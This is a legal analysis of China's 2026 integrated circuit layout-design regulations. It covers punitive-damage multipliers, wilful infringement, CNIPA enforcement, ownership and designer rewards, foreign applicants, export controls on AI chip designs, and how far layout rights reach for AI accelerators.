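The multiple is the total award, not an addition to the base. Article 12 of the interpretation caps the total at five times the base, excluding expenses. If courts added the multiple to the base, a multiplier of five would produce an award of six times the base, above the cap.

Article 46 lets the court set total compensation, including the ordinary amount, at one to five times that amount. A multiplier of three therefore gives the charger company RMB 1.2 million before expenses, not RMB 1.6 million, and a multiplier of one adds nothing to ordinary compensation.

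The multiplier for punitive damages need not be a whole number. CMS notes that courts often used whole multiples mechanically, but can now choose figures such as 2.1 or 4.8. That should help in borderline cases, where a judge who considers double compensation too harsh can choose 1.4 instead of refusing punitive damages.

The decree leaves a problem when the base is a licence fee, because courts may multiply the fee twice. Suppose the fee for eight million chips would have been RMB 320,000, and the court sets ordinary compensation at one and a half times that, or RMB 480,000. A punitive multiplier of five would raise the award to RMB 2.4 million, seven and a half times the fee. Article 46 appears to permit this. Article 8 of the interpretation, however, directs courts to set the base by reference to the licence fee and doesn't mention a multiple of it. Jiao (2026), in *China's Revised Punitive-Damages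 Interpretation for IP Disputes*, nevertheless describes this base as a multiple of a reasonable royalty. Courts can avoid the worst of the problem by considering the copier's bad faith only when they set the punitive multiplier.

### Wilful infringement

Article 6 of the interpretation lists situations in which a court may find that the defendant acted wilfully, unless the defendant produces enough evidence to the contrary. The ones most likely to matter for layouts are these:

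- The defendant carries on after effective notice from the holder.
- The defendant came into contact with the right through employment, cooperation, a licence, distribution or contract negotiations with the holder.
- The defendant settles with the holder, promises to stop and then infringes again.
- The defendant hides who controls the business, for example by setting up an affiliated company, in order to escape liability.

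A foundry that makes extra controllers and sells them on its own account fits the second situation well, because it received the layout file through its work for the charger company. The second situation does not cover a rival that buys a controller in a shop and traces it. The rival's engineers know they are copying, but they may not know that the layout is registered. The register is public, so a court could reasonably ask why the rival did not check it before copying the chip. A letter from the holder would remove any doubt that the rival knew of the registration when it made later sales.

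The energy-meter case shows a gap in the list. Zhao Cong had seen HiTrend's layout as an employee, but the defendant was Renergy, which had no such relationship with HiTrend. Chen Qiang had been a manager at HiTrend before running Renergy, but the list refers to someone who *is* a manager or controller of the holder. A court would therefore have to rely on the general test, which includes the relationship between the parties, or on the list's final item, "other circumstances", though it would probably do so without much difficulty.

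A company that keeps selling after receiving a letter alleging infringement is not always acting wilfully. It may have an independent expert's opinion that the part in question is conventional, or dated drafts showing that its own engineers developed the layout. This evidence may not win the case, but it can rebut the suggestion that the company knew it was infringing.

### Serious circumstances

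The infringement must be wilful and the circumstances serious. Under Article 7 of the interpretation, circumstances are serious if the defendant repeats an infringement after an administrative penalty or a court ruling, defies a preservation order without good reason, or forges, destroys or hides evidence. They are also serious if the defendant makes infringement its business, earns huge profits from it or badly damages the holder's goodwill or market share, or if the infringement harms or may harm the national or public interest. CMS notes that courts must now find the circumstances serious when one of these items applies, whereas the previous version only permitted it.

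The items on evidence and court orders are fairly easy to apply, but the one on "huge" profits is harder because the interpretation gives no figure. Renergy's profit from selling more than 10 million chips might qualify, but only some of it would come from the two copied parts. HiTrend could also have argued that it lost market share, since both companies sold chips for the same kind of meter.

If a court today treated Renergy's infringement as wilful and serious, and accepted the old award, minus expenses, as the base, the maximum would be somewhat under RMB 16 million. HiTrend originally asked for RMB 15 million. It is uncertain whether a court could use such an estimate as the base, because Article 8 of the interpretation excludes statutory damages and a defendant would argue that a judge's rough estimate is much the same thing. The holder would have a better case if the estimate were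 based on actual sales figures.

Under Articles 2 to 4, a holder seeking punitive damages must also state the amount, how it was calculated and the facts behind the claim. It can add the claim until the end of oral argument at first instance. If it adds the claim on appeal, the court can only try to mediate. A holder that ignores a reminder from the court and claims only ordinary compensation can't bring a second lawsuit for punitive damages.

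### What CNIPA can take away

Article 45 lets the holder or another interested party ask CNIPA to deal with an infringement instead of suing. If CNIPA finds infringement, it can order the infringer to stop, and confiscate and destroy the infringing products. Either side can challenge the decision in court. If the infringer neither sues in time nor stops, CNIPA can ask a court to enforce the order. CNIPA can mediate on compensation if the parties ask, but it can't award any, so a holder whose opponent refuses to pay must still sue.

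This power to confiscate dates from the 2001 Regulations. It goes further than the rule for patents, which lets the authorities order an infringer to stop but not seize the goods.

CNIPA's administrative enforcement measures of November 2001 set out the procedure, and presumably still apply where they do not conflict with the decree. They set up a committee that handles each case with a panel of three or more officials. The accused company has 15 days to reply, and the panel may hold a hearing and commission an expert comparison at the parties' expense. The holder can't use this procedure if either side has already taken the dispute to court.

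The committee's power to investigate could be more useful to the holder than its power to mediate. It can inspect premises, take samples, copy contracts and account books, and forbid a company from destroying or moving evidence. The charger company could go to CNIPA first and sue for compensation later, when there may be an official record of how many chips the rival made. The measures do not specify whether the holder can obtain copies of the account books.

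Article 27 of the measures sets out what CNIPA destroys:

| Infringer | What CNIPA confiscates and destroys |
|---|---|
| Company that copies the layout | Drawings, masks, special-purpose equipment and the chips |
| Company that knowingly sells the chips | The chips |
| Company that knowingly sells products containing the chips | The chips, after removal from unsold products; the whole product if the company refuses to remove them |

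"Knowingly" here includes sellers who had reasonable grounds to know. For a manufacturer with 20,000 unsold chargers, removing the controllers might cost more than the chargers are worth. A rival that loses its masks must buy a new set before it can sell even a lawful version of the chip.

An infringer can delay enforcement by challenging CNIPA's decision in court. Under the measures, CNIPA's order stays in force during the lawsuit. But under the decree, CNIPA can ask a court to enforce the order only if the infringer has neither sued nor stopped infringing, so it is unclear who would enforce it while a lawsuit is pending.

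According to CCTV's summary, CNIPA's draft Implementing Rules would limit its review to the original parts that the holder relies on, which should make cases shorter. CNIPA could also refuse to suspend a case when the reasons for suspension are clearly untenable. This matters more now that any accused company can request cancellation of the registration and ask CNIPA to wait for the result. The summary does not mention deadlines for a decision.

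CNIPA's yearly statistics on layouts do not cover infringement disputes, so it is hard to judge how much this route has achieved in 25 years. A holder that mainly wants money has little reason to use this route except to gather evidence.

CNIPA's order can still affect a later award. Under the interpretation, infringing again after an administrative penalty makes the circumstances serious. Chinese law treats confiscation of illegal goods as an administrative penalty, so if CNIPA confiscated a rival's stock in 2029 and the rival copied the same sensor again in 2030, the second infringement should qualify. An order only to stop infringing may not count as a penalty, in which case the holder would have to rely on the list's final, open-ended item.

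### Stopping the copier before the trial

The 2026 regulations drop the 2001 article on court orders before a lawsuit (Article 32 in WIPO's translation), but holders have lost little because the Civil Procedure Law also allows such orders.

Under that law, anyone who faces irreparable harm in an urgent situation can apply before suing for an order that freezes property or requires or forbids particular acts. The applicant must provide security, and the court must decide within 48 hours of accepting the application. If the applicant doesn't sue within 30 days, the order lapses. The same law lets courts preserve evidence before a lawsuit. The punitive-damages interpretation lists defying such orders as a serious circumstance.

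Holders may find the orders hard to get. The Supreme People's Court's 2018 rules on such orders in intellectual property cases require judges to consider how stable the applicant's right is and how the harm to each side compares. An untested layout registration is weak evidence of a stable right. A judge would also struggle to compare the layers of two chips in 48 hours. The charger company's chances would be much better if it already had an expert report, and better still if the registration had survived a cancellation request.

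The harm must also be irreparable. If the rival has been selling the controller for two years, the court may conclude that money can compensate for a few more months of sales. The case for an order is stronger when the rival is about to sign a long-term contract with the charger company's main customer, or is moving its assets so that it can't pay.

### No fines for copying and no crime

Chinese law does not provide for fining layout copiers or ordinary patent infringers. Trademark infringers can be fined, as can copyright infringers who also harm the public interest. Because layout copiers aren't fined, Article 13 of the interpretation, under which courts take account of fines already paid when they choose a multiplier, will rarely matter in layout cases.

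Judges can still fine a copier for obstructing the court. The Civil Procedure Law lets them fine an organisation up to RMB 1 million, and detain the people responsible, for forging or destroying important evidence or for refusing to obey a final judgment.

Copying a registered layout is not a crime in China. The Criminal Law's chapter on intellectual property covers trademarks, patent counterfeiting, copyright and trade secrets, but not layouts. Someone who steals an unpublished layout file may commit a trade-secret offence, whether or not the layout is registered.

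### Penalties for false applications

The decree borrowed the duty not to file false applications from patent law, but it adds no penalty for breaching it beyond rejection or cancellation. Under the Implementing Rules of the Patent Law, the authorities can also fine a patent applicant up to RMB 100,000 for applications that do not rest on genuine inventive activity.

Some general rules may partly make up for this. Under CNIPA's 2022 credit management rules, submitting false material to obtain an official confirmation of rights counts as dishonest conduct, which can make it harder to get public funding and preferential treatment. If CNIPA applies these rules to layouts, the penalty would be a fitting one for companies that register minor layouts to qualify for benefits, because they would risk losing those benefits. A company that obtained tax relief with a false registration may also have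 to repay the tax, with penalties.

A holder who sues on a registration it knows to be false may also have to pay the defendant's lawyers' fees and other reasonable expenses. Since 2021, defendants have been able to recover these by proving that an intellectual property lawsuit was an abuse of rights. This compensates the defendant but hardly punishes the plaintiff, and it is difficult to prove that the plaintiff knew the registration was false. None of these rules affects an applicant who honestly registers a worthless layout.

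### Will copiers be deterred?

Cui expects punitive damages to deter copying, partly because the new filing requirements make the original parts of a layout easier to verify. Results from other fields only partly support this prediction.

The Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal applied punitive damages in 58 cases in the seven years after it opened in January 2019, for a total of RMB 2.05 billion, according to Yi (2026), in *最高人民法院知識產權法庭七年來適用懲罰性賠償合計 20.5 億元*. The average was more than RMB 35 million per case, about 11 times the award in the energy-meter case.

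A few very large cases raise that average. In 2024 the tribunal ordered the electric-car maker WM Motor to pay its competitor Geely about RMB 640 million for misusing trade secrets, with a multiplier of two. The average for the other 57 cases is about RMB 25 million. WM Motor was already in insolvency proceedings, so Geely was unlikely to collect the full amount. A small chip company with no factory and few assets could be just as unlikely to pay in full.

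Across all Chinese courts, the sums are smaller. CMS reports that courts have awarded punitive damages in 1,471 cases since 2021. The 505 cases in 2025 brought total compensation of RMB 1.8 billion, an average of RMB 3.6 million each. The courts decide several hundred thousand intellectual property cases a year, many of them small copyright disputes, so perhaps one in a thousand ends in punitive damages. Punitive awards are becoming more common quickly, but a copier could still reasonably expect to pay ordinary compensation.

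Layout holders may also be awarded less than the owners of valuable patents. Yi cites a deputy chief judge of the tribunal, who explained that the tribunal awards more when the innovation is substantial and the harm is great, and less when the innovation is ordinary and the infringement is minor. A layout can be original without being much of an advance, and the copied part may be a small fraction of the chip.

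In the charger example, a multiplier of five would cost the rival RMB 2.3 million including the holder's expenses, against a profit of RMB 1.6 million. The rival could still expect to profit from copying if it thought its chance of losing such a case was below about 70%. It would also have saved part of the development cost. The figures are invented, and a finding that the sensor accounted for half the profit would change the result considerably.

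For most copiers, having to stop and redesign the chip is probably the greater threat, but delay weakens it. The final judgment in the energy-meter case came more than four years after HiTrend bought the chips. After that long, a copier may have moved on to another product. An early court order would therefore often help the holder more than a higher multiplier in the final judgment.

### Copying before 15 October 2026

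The new multiplier should not apply to sales made before the decree took effect. The decree has no transitional provision on compensation, so the Legislation Law's general rule against retroactivity applies. The exception for rules that better protect people's rights fits poorly here, because punitive damages would protect the holder by increasing the copier's burden.

If copying began before 15 October and continued after it, courts will probably split the period at that date. The tribunal did something similar in Geely's case, where it applied the multiplier to profits from May 2019 onwards. The amendment introducing punitive damages for trade secrets had taken effect that April.

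Suppose an older chip has the same figures as the charger controller, and the copier sold five million units before 15 October 2026 and three million after it. The ordinary compensation of RMB 400,000 divides into RMB 250,000 for the earlier sales and RMB 150,000 for the later ones. If a multiplier of three applies only to the later sales, the holder would receive RMB 1 million, including RMB 300,000 for expenses, instead of RMB 1.5 million.

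A holder could seek punitive damages for earlier sales under Article 1185 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021. The argument has some merit because the Code covers every kind of intellectual property. But the Code gives no multiplier, and the interpretation requires courts to stay within the range set by law. The decree set the first range for layouts, so for earlier sales a court would have to use the range for patents or refuse the claim.

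The licence-fee step is less difficult. A court applying the 2001 rule could already treat a licence fee as evidence of the holder's loss, since the holder lost at least the fee the copier should have paid.

The old rule will remain relevant for some time because holders generally have three years to sue after they learn of an infringement and who is responsible. They can therefore sue until late 2029, and sometimes later, over sales made before October 2026.

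No lawsuit over a layout appears to have made the news in the seven weeks after the decree took effect. The business news site TMTPost did report on 22 November that Jiangyin Changdian Advanced Packaging had sued Xinde Semiconductor in Nanjing over chip packaging, but that suit rests on six invention patents. Changdian wants the court to stop Xinde from making and selling the packaging products, and claims about RMB 360 million for its losses and expenses, 24 times what HiTrend asked for in China's best-known layout case. The court has not yet heard Changdian's case. Packaging techniques are generally a matter for patents, so we can learn little about the new layout rules from this suit.

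## Who can own and sell the right, and where do foreign companies stand?

The charger company owns the layout its engineers drew at work, without needing them to sign it over. Article 13 of the 2026 Regulations gives the exclusive right to the creator, and an organisation counts as the creator if it directs the work and takes responsibility for it. An engineer who designs a chip at home, without instructions from anyone, owns the layout.

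Under Article 14, parties who create a layout together can agree who will own it. Without a clear agreement, they own it jointly. Article 15 also leaves the ownership of commissioned work to the contract, but if the contract doesn't settle it, the contractor owns the right. Suppose the charger company pays a design house to draw its next controller, and the contract covers only the price, the delivery date and the chip's performance. The design house then owns the right and could license the layout to the charger company's competitors. The charger company could presumably still use the layout it paid for, but no article guarantees this.

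Under Article 36, joint owners can make their own arrangements. If they make none, each may use the layout or grant non-exclusive licences without asking the others, but must share the licence fees. Anything else, such as selling the right or granting an exclusive licence, needs everyone's consent. These default rules suit companies better than universities. If the charger company and a university own a layout jointly, the company can make chips and keep the profit, while the university, which has no products, must share its licence fees. It is unclear whether one owner can sue a copier alone, because the article does not mention lawsuits.

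### Selling, licensing and borrowing

Article 35 sets out the formalities:

| Transaction | Contract | Step at CNIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or other transfer | Written | Registration; the transfer takes effect on that date |
| Licence | Written | Filing within three months of the contract taking effect |
| Pledge as security for a loan | No form specified | Joint registration by the owner and the lender |

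The date of registration matters if an owner sells the same right twice. If the charger company signs a contract with one buyer on 1 March and another on 10 March, and CNIPA registers only the second sale, the second buyer should get the right. The first buyer would have to claim compensation for breach of contract.

The decree sets no penalty for failing to file a licence and does not invalidate an unfiled one. Licensors still have a reason to file, because a licence on record is good evidence of the layout's normal fee if they later sue a copier.

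Even after the formalities are complete, buyers and lenders face the risk that CNIPA will cancel the registration, which would leave a buyer with nothing for their money. A careful buyer would read the statement of originality, look for conventional designs that resemble the areas it names, and make the seller promise a refund if CNIPA cancels. The right also loses value quickly. A bank that accepted the charger layout as security in 2034 would hold a right that expires in June 2037.

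### What designers must receive

Article 16, which is new, requires an organisation that owns a layout as its creator to give eligible staff "reasonable" rewards and remuneration under the Law on Promoting the Transformation of Scientific and Technological Achievements. China's patent rules have referred to the same law since January 2024.

Cui explains that employers and designers can agree on the amount, form and timing. If they have no agreement, the law sets minimum shares:

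- If the organisation sells or licenses the layout, the designers receive at least 50% of the net income.
- If it contributes the layout to another company in return for shares, they receive at least 50% of those shares.
- If it uses the layout itself or with a partner, they receive at least 5% of the yearly operating profit for three to five years.

Suppose the charger company has no agreement with its designers. It licenses the layout to another manufacturer for RMB 1 million and spends RMB 200,000 arranging the deal, so it owes the designers at least half of the remaining RMB 800,000, or RMB 400,000. It also earns RMB 3 million a year in operating profit from its own controllers. Five percent of that is RMB 150,000 a year, or RMB 450,000 over three years and RMB 750,000 over five.

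The company would probably dispute the second calculation. The law refers to the profit from using the achievement, but the controller's sales also depend on its circuit, its software and the company's sales staff. If the layout accounted for a quarter of the profit, the yearly payment would fall to RMB 37,500. As in infringement cases, the decree gives no method for dividing the profit.

The gap between 50% and 5% gives companies a strong reason to settle rewards in advance, especially if they plan to license their layouts. Under the law, a company can also set the terms in internal rules if it consults its technical staff and publishes the rules internally. State research institutes and universities must meet the minimum shares even when they make an agreement. A private company can pay less, but a few hundred yuan for a very profitable layout might not be "reasonable".

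Article 16 does not distinguish between Chinese and foreign employers, so it should apply to a foreign group's design centre in Shanghai if the centre is a Chinese company. It is less clear how to calculate the share when a contract gives the right to the centre's parent company abroad, because the centre may then have no licence income or product sales from which to pay it. Foreign groups with design staff in China would benefit from settling the terms in writing.

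### Which foreign layouts qualify?

Foreign layouts can get the same protection as Chinese ones. Under Article 4, a foreign creator's layout qualifies if the owner put it into commercial use in China before anywhere else, or if the creator's country has an agreement with China on layout protection or belongs to a treaty on it that China has also joined.

The second condition covers most of the world's chip industry because TRIPS binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU countries. China joined the WTO in December 2001, two months after its first layout regulations took effect.

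One of the duties that TRIPS took over from the Washington Treaty is to treat companies from other member countries like domestic ones. The treaty itself failed largely because the United States and Japan, then the leading chip producers, refused to sign it. They objected to its minimum term of eight years and its generous rules on compulsory licences, which let someone use a layout without the owner's consent. TRIPS raised the term to ten years and replaced the licensing rules. Its Articles 35 to 38 and the parts of the treaty they incorporate correspond closely to the decree:

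| Subject | International rule | 2026 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Holder controls the import, sale and distribution of the layout, chips and products containing them | Articles 11 and 44: the same |
| Innocent buyers | May sell stock they hold or have ordered, but owe a reasonable royalty after notice | Article 47: the same |
| Compulsory licences | Only for public non-commercial use or against anti-competitive conduct | Article 40: the same |
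| Term | At least ten years; may end 15 years after creation | Article 17: ten years, with the 15-year limit |
| Time limit for registration | At least two years from the first commercial exploitation | Article 26: two years |
| Foreign applicants | Countries may require them to appoint an agent | Article 5: must use a Chinese patent agency |

China meets the international standard but offers the shortest term and filing period the standard allows. TRIPS sets no minimum for punitive damages, so the decree's multiplier of up to five exceeds China's obligations. Foreign holders can claim these damages on the same terms as Chinese holders.

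Article 5 requires foreign applicants with no habitual residence or place of business in China to hire a legally established patent agency to register a layout and handle any other matters concerning it with CNIPA. This adds to the cost, but the Washington Treaty explicitly permits it as an exception to equal treatment, and many countries have a similar rule for patents.

### The deadline for foreign chips

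The two-year filing period is a greater obstacle than the agency. The period starts when a chip first goes on sale anywhere in the world, so a foreign company can lose its chance to register before it has sold any chips in China. As of 5 December 2026, it is too late to register any chip that first went on sale before 5 December 2024.

Suppose an American company starts selling a sensor chip in the United States in January 2025, registers the layout there, and opens a sales office in Shenzhen in March 2027. By then, the Chinese filing period has been over for two months. The American registration doesn't help, because the treaty that lets patent applicants rely on an earlier foreign filing doesn't cover layouts.

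Chinese companies have the same two years, and American law sets the same limit for registration in the United States. But Chinese companies are more likely to be thinking of the Chinese market when they launch a chip. A foreign company may have to decide whether to file in China before it knows whether the chip will sell. A company that files in China when it files at home keeps the option of protection there.

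### Can Chinese companies copy foreign chips?

Under the decree, a Chinese company that copies a registered foreign layout faces the same claims as one that copies a Chinese layout. The text therefore does not support a reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware article on the decree, which suggests that China is still happy for its companies to copy chips from abroad.

The claim is closer to the truth for any particular foreign chip, because few foreign layouts are registered. CNIPA's statistics show 593 foreign applications from 2017 to 2025, out of about 100,600 in total. Nearly all rights from earlier applications have expired, so even if CNIPA registered all 593, foreign applications would account for only about 600 of the rights now in force, plus any from 2026. A single large chip company may sell thousands of different products. For most foreign chips on the market, the original maker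 therefore has no layout right to enforce.

These figures probably understate foreign interest somewhat. A foreign group can have its Chinese subsidiary own and register a layout, and CNIPA presumably counts that application as domestic. There are no public figures on how often this happens.

Foreign companies may also have good reasons not to register layouts in China. They gain little from the tax relief and local benefits that encourage Chinese companies to register, and they often have patents that cover the circuit in several countries. Layout rights also attract little interest elsewhere. Brazil has had a similar right since 2007, but its patent office received only seven applications in 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's 2026 IC Layout-Design Reform and Lessons for Brazil's IP Agenda* (2026). The low number of foreign registrations in China is therefore weak evidence that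 foreign companies distrust Chinese courts or CNIPA in particular.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese courts treat foreign holders equally in practice. The energy-meter case, the lithium-battery case and Tianwei's case over its display chip were all disputes between Chinese companies. Without a series of cases brought by foreign holders, nobody can compare their success rates or awards with those of Chinese holders.

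A foreign company that has not registered its layout in China still has some remedies against copying. Besides relying on patents or copyright, or having a copier's own registration cancelled, it may be able to use a registration in another country to stop imports of the copies there. The American company in the example could not use layout rights to stop sales of a copy in Shenzhen, but it could sue an importer who brought the same chips into the United States.

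Foreign companies can also be sued, because Chinese holders can use any registration still in force against a foreign chip on sale in China. A foreign company should therefore keep its design records for every chip it sells there, including those it never registers.

### Selling Chinese layouts abroad

Under Article 35, Chinese owners who transfer a layout right to a foreign person or company must also complete the procedures required by other laws, administrative regulations and "relevant state provisions". The rule doesn't ban these transfers or create its own approval requirement.

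The most important of the other rules concern technology exports. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. For technologies outside the catalogue, the exporter generally only has to register the contract. The government last adjusted the catalogue in July 2025, and its notice places technologies with both civilian and military uses under the stricter export-control system.

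The "relevant state provisions" almost certainly include the State Council General Office's 2018 trial measures on transferring intellectual property abroad, which explicitly cover layout rights. When a transfer is part of a restricted technology export or a foreign takeover under security review, officials consider how it would affect national security and China's ability to innovate in key technologies.

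On 16 October 2026, the day after the decree took effect, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them connected with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controks* (2026) lists chip design technologies among them. These are for three-dimensional flash memory and for "2.5-dimensional" and three-dimensional AI chips, which place several pieces of silicon side by side or on top of one another in one package. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) also mentions memory chips. All of these technologies would be restricted, not banned, so exporters would need a licence.

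Rong's magazine article on the proposals, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), describes the threshold for chips as fairly low. The conditions include manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below, floating-point capability, and advanced packaging. Rong concludes that companies such as Huawei's chip division HiSilicon and the AI chip designer Cambricon could not freely sell their design drawings and intellectual property abroad, but could still export finished chips. The commerce ministry's answers to press questions confirm that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies.

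The ministry did not wait for the final catalogue. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with it beforehand in three main situations:

- They transfer ownership of the technology, for example by selling the intellectual property.
- They license technology from China for use abroad.
- The owner of the technology, or whoever controls the owner, changes to a foreign party.

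The third situation closes a gap in Article 35, which doesn't apply when a foreign investor buys a whole chip company. The investor gains control of the company's layouts, but the company still owns the rights to them, so there is no transfer. The temporary registration does apply to such a deal if the company has listed technology.

These rules would barely affect the charger company. Its controller uses an old manufacturing process and does no AI calculations, so the company could sell the layout right to a German buyer after registering the export contract and then the transfer. A Chinese designer of a 7-nanometre AI processor with stacked memory would have to register the planned sale with the ministry now, and would probably need a licence once the new catalogue is in force. Owning the exclusive right in the layout would not exempt the designer from these export controls.

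### The report about Taiwan and South Korea

The Tom's Hardware article also states that Chinese chipmakers "will be allowed to produce their designs in Taiwan or South Korea". This is wrong, because none of the decree's 54 articles covers where a company may have its chips made.

On 21 July 2026, two days before Premier Li signed the decree, the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry had asked for views on restrictions that would stop overseas chipmakers, including Taiwan's TSMC, from producing advanced chips designed by companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. The ministry had not yet decided. Reuters summarised the report in *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

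Anton Shilov, who wrote the Tom's Hardware article on the decree, had also covered these proposals in *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (2026), whose summary describes the restrictions as "only potential". Two weeks later, the Reuters report on the decree, carried by AsiaOne, mentioned the proposals as background but did not report that China had allowed production abroad. Shilov seems to have expected the decree to contain the proposed ban and, when it didn't, concluded that the government had decided to permit overseas manufacturing. But layout regulations were an unlikely place for such a ban, and the Financial Times had reported that the measures could go into the export catalogue.

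The October draft of that catalogue is much milder than the July proposals. Xinhua reported that companies sending AI chip designs abroad for manufacture would qualify for automatic licensing and could export almost as soon as they filed the paperwork. Joint research using foreign resources and Chinese-run computing centres abroad would also qualify.

The ministry says in its answers that officials listened to leading companies before publishing the draft, but it does not describe what the companies said. Chip designers would have had reason to object to a ban, since no Chinese foundry can match TSMC's most advanced processes. Automatic licensing still gives the government a new record of which advanced designs go abroad and which factories receive them. The government could also tighten the conditions later without setting up a new system.

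The temporary registration covers licences for use abroad, but the notice does not specifically mention contract manufacturing, so companies face some uncertainty in the meantime. A foundry needs permission to reproduce a layout, and that permission could count as such a licence. The ministry also clearly regards sending a design abroad for manufacture as a technology export, so a cautious company would register.

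The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the registration duty applies until the final rules are ready, and no final catalogue appears to have come out by early December.

In November, after new US rules, TSMC suspended some advanced orders it had already accepted from Chinese designers, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. TSMC generally restricted the affected customers to older technology. A Chinese AI chip company that wants to manufacture in Taiwan is therefore currently more likely to face TSMC's restrictions than a Chinese ban.

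### Countermeasures against other countries

Article 53, which the 2001 Regulations did not have, lets China take "corresponding measures" against a country or region that adopts discriminatory bans, restrictions or similar measures against China in layout protection. China's 2021 laws on data security and personal information contain similar clauses.

A foreign law that barred Chinese companies from registering layouts would trigger the article. American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment should not, because they restrict trade but do not take away Chinese companies' layout rights in the United States.

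The decree does not specify who would decide on countermeasures or what they could be. China might, for example, stop accepting layout applications from the other country's companies. That could put China in breach of TRIPS, because WTO rules generally require a member to bring a formal dispute before it retaliates. The direct effect would be small because so few foreign layouts are on the Chinese register, so the article probably matters more as a warning.

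### Who can see the filed drawings?

Foreign companies may worry that the drawings they file will reach Chinese competitors, and Chinese companies have the same concern about each other. Under Article 50, access depends on the form in which the company files:

| Material | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|
| Register | Anyone, who may also ask for a copy |
| Paper copies or drawings | Anyone, on request |
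| Electronic copies or drawings | State bodies that need them for their legal duties, for example in a lawsuit |
| Statement of originality | Not specified |
| Sample chips | Not specified |

Filing electronically is the obvious precaution. CNIPA's 2001 Implementing Rules also let applicants keep up to half of a layout's area confidential if the chip was not yet on the market. That rule presumably applies until the new Implementing Rules replace it.

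Article 32 requires CNIPA's staff and "relevant personnel" to keep unpublished material secret, and Article 5 puts the same duty on patent agencies. Article 48 sets the penalties. An official who leaks a layout faces disciplinary action, and further liability if the leak involves state or trade secrets. An agency faces the penalties in the Patent Agency Regulations, which include a fine of up to RMB 100,000 and, in serious cases, the loss of its licence. The fine is small compared with the value of a major chip design, so the risk of losing the licence is probably the stronger deterrent.

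These rules deal reasonably well with curious competitors and careless staff, but they offer less reassurance to a company worried mainly about the Chinese state. The exception for state bodies lists lawsuits and administrative proceedings only as examples, and the decree doesn't require anyone to tell the owner when another authority consults the drawings. There appears to be no public record of officials passing registered layouts to a competitor, but an owner would have trouble finding out if they did.

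Opponents in a lawsuit will also normally see the drawings, since a court can't compare two layouts without them. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2020 rules on evidence in intellectual property cases, judges can limit who sees confidential material and require those people to sign a confidentiality undertaking. A holder should ask for these protections before handing over anything not already visible in the chip.

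Filing is riskier for a company whose chip is hard to reverse-engineer. The charger controller's drawings reveal little that a determined competitor could not learn from the chip itself, but drawings of a leading-edge processor could save a competitor a lot of difficult laboratory work. The processor's owner therefore has more to lose from a leak. It also has less to gain from registering, because the design is so hard to copy from the finished chip.

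## How much copying can these rules stop, including of AI chips?

A company that registers its layout in time can stop a competitor from tracing the chip and selling the result, but not from building a different chip that does the same job. Its right covers only the layout, not the chip's architecture (how it divides the work between processing units and memory) or its instruction set (the list of commands its programs can use). The layout may be much of what is worth copying in a simple analog chip, but it usually isn't in an AI chip.

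### Three copiers

Layout rules exist for cases where a competitor buys the charger controller, photographs its layers, redraws them and orders chips from a foundry with a manufacturing process much like the original one. If the registration is valid and the copied parts are original, the competitor has to stop and pay.

If another competitor opens the same controller, works out the circuit and has its own engineers draw a new layout, the layout right does not cover the resulting chip. That chip may take just as many customers from the charger company, since it senses the battery in the same way and fits the same socket. American law also lets a competitor study a chip and create a different layout that performs the same function, according to the law firm Revision Legal.

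An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the many multiplications that AI models need. Suppose one has 64 identical blocks, each with a grid of multipliers and its own memory, and an instruction set of 200 commands. A competitor designs a chip with the same number of blocks, division of memory and commands, so that customers can run their existing programs on it. Its engineers write their own description of the circuits, and software places the transistors. The two chips may behave almost identically but have no wires in the same place.

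| What the copier takes | Does the layout right reach it? | Other rights that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| The arrangement of an analog chip, for a similar process | Yes, if the copied part is original and registered | Patents |
| The function of the chip, with a new layout | No | Patents |
| The architecture or instruction set of an AI accelerator | No | Patents; trade secrets if the copier used confidential documents |
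| The accelerator's software | No | Copyright; trade secrets for unpublished source code |

Some parts of an AI chip resemble the charger controller. The circuits that exchange data with memory at high speed, generate the clock signal or measure temperature are partly analog, and engineers still arrange much of them by hand. A competitor that copied an original layout for one of these circuits would infringe, even if the circuit were a small part of the chip. Removing it would require a new set of masks, which costs millions of dollars for an advanced process. The competitor can avoid this by designing its own circuit or licensing one.

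Much of an AI chip's value also lies outside the silicon. In its letter recommending the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads for a stock-market listing, CITIC Securities (2025) says Nvidia's CUDA programming system has attracted millions of developers since 2006. CITIC expects CUDA-compatible newcomers to grow quickly. To be compatible, a company needs software that runs existing CUDA programs, which it could not get by copying Nvidia's chip layout.

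### New processes and automated layout

A copier can rarely send a traced layout to another factory unchanged, according to Kasch's *The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act* (1992), because every manufacturing process has design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum distance between wires. A typical process already had about 100 or more of these rules in 1992. If the copied shapes break the new factory's rules, the chip may not work. The copier has to adjust the shapes, check them by computer, simulate the timing and power consumption again, and write new tests. It then has to learn to manufacture the chip with few enough defects to make a profit.

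Kasch distinguishes "slavish copying", in which the copier reproduces the layout line by line, from "barren copying", in which the copier does just enough engineering to make the copied layout work. In Kasch's view, the growing complexity of chips had largely ended slavish copying by 1992, but barren copying remained possible and could still infringe. The Shanghai court in the energy-meter case similarly disregarded differences that came from the companies' manufacturing processes. A modest change of process therefore makes copying more expensive without making it lawful. A large change, such as from older flat transistors to newer upright FinFETs, forces engineers to rearrange so much that the result may well be a new layout.

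The process barrier is lower today for many simple chips. In the early 1980s, American chip makers mostly had their own factories, each with its own process. Two Chinese design companies may now use the same foundry and design rules, so a layout traced from one company's chip might need little adjustment before the other could manufacture it. Kasch predicted that the most common manufacturing technology would become a commodity and that slavish copying would return.

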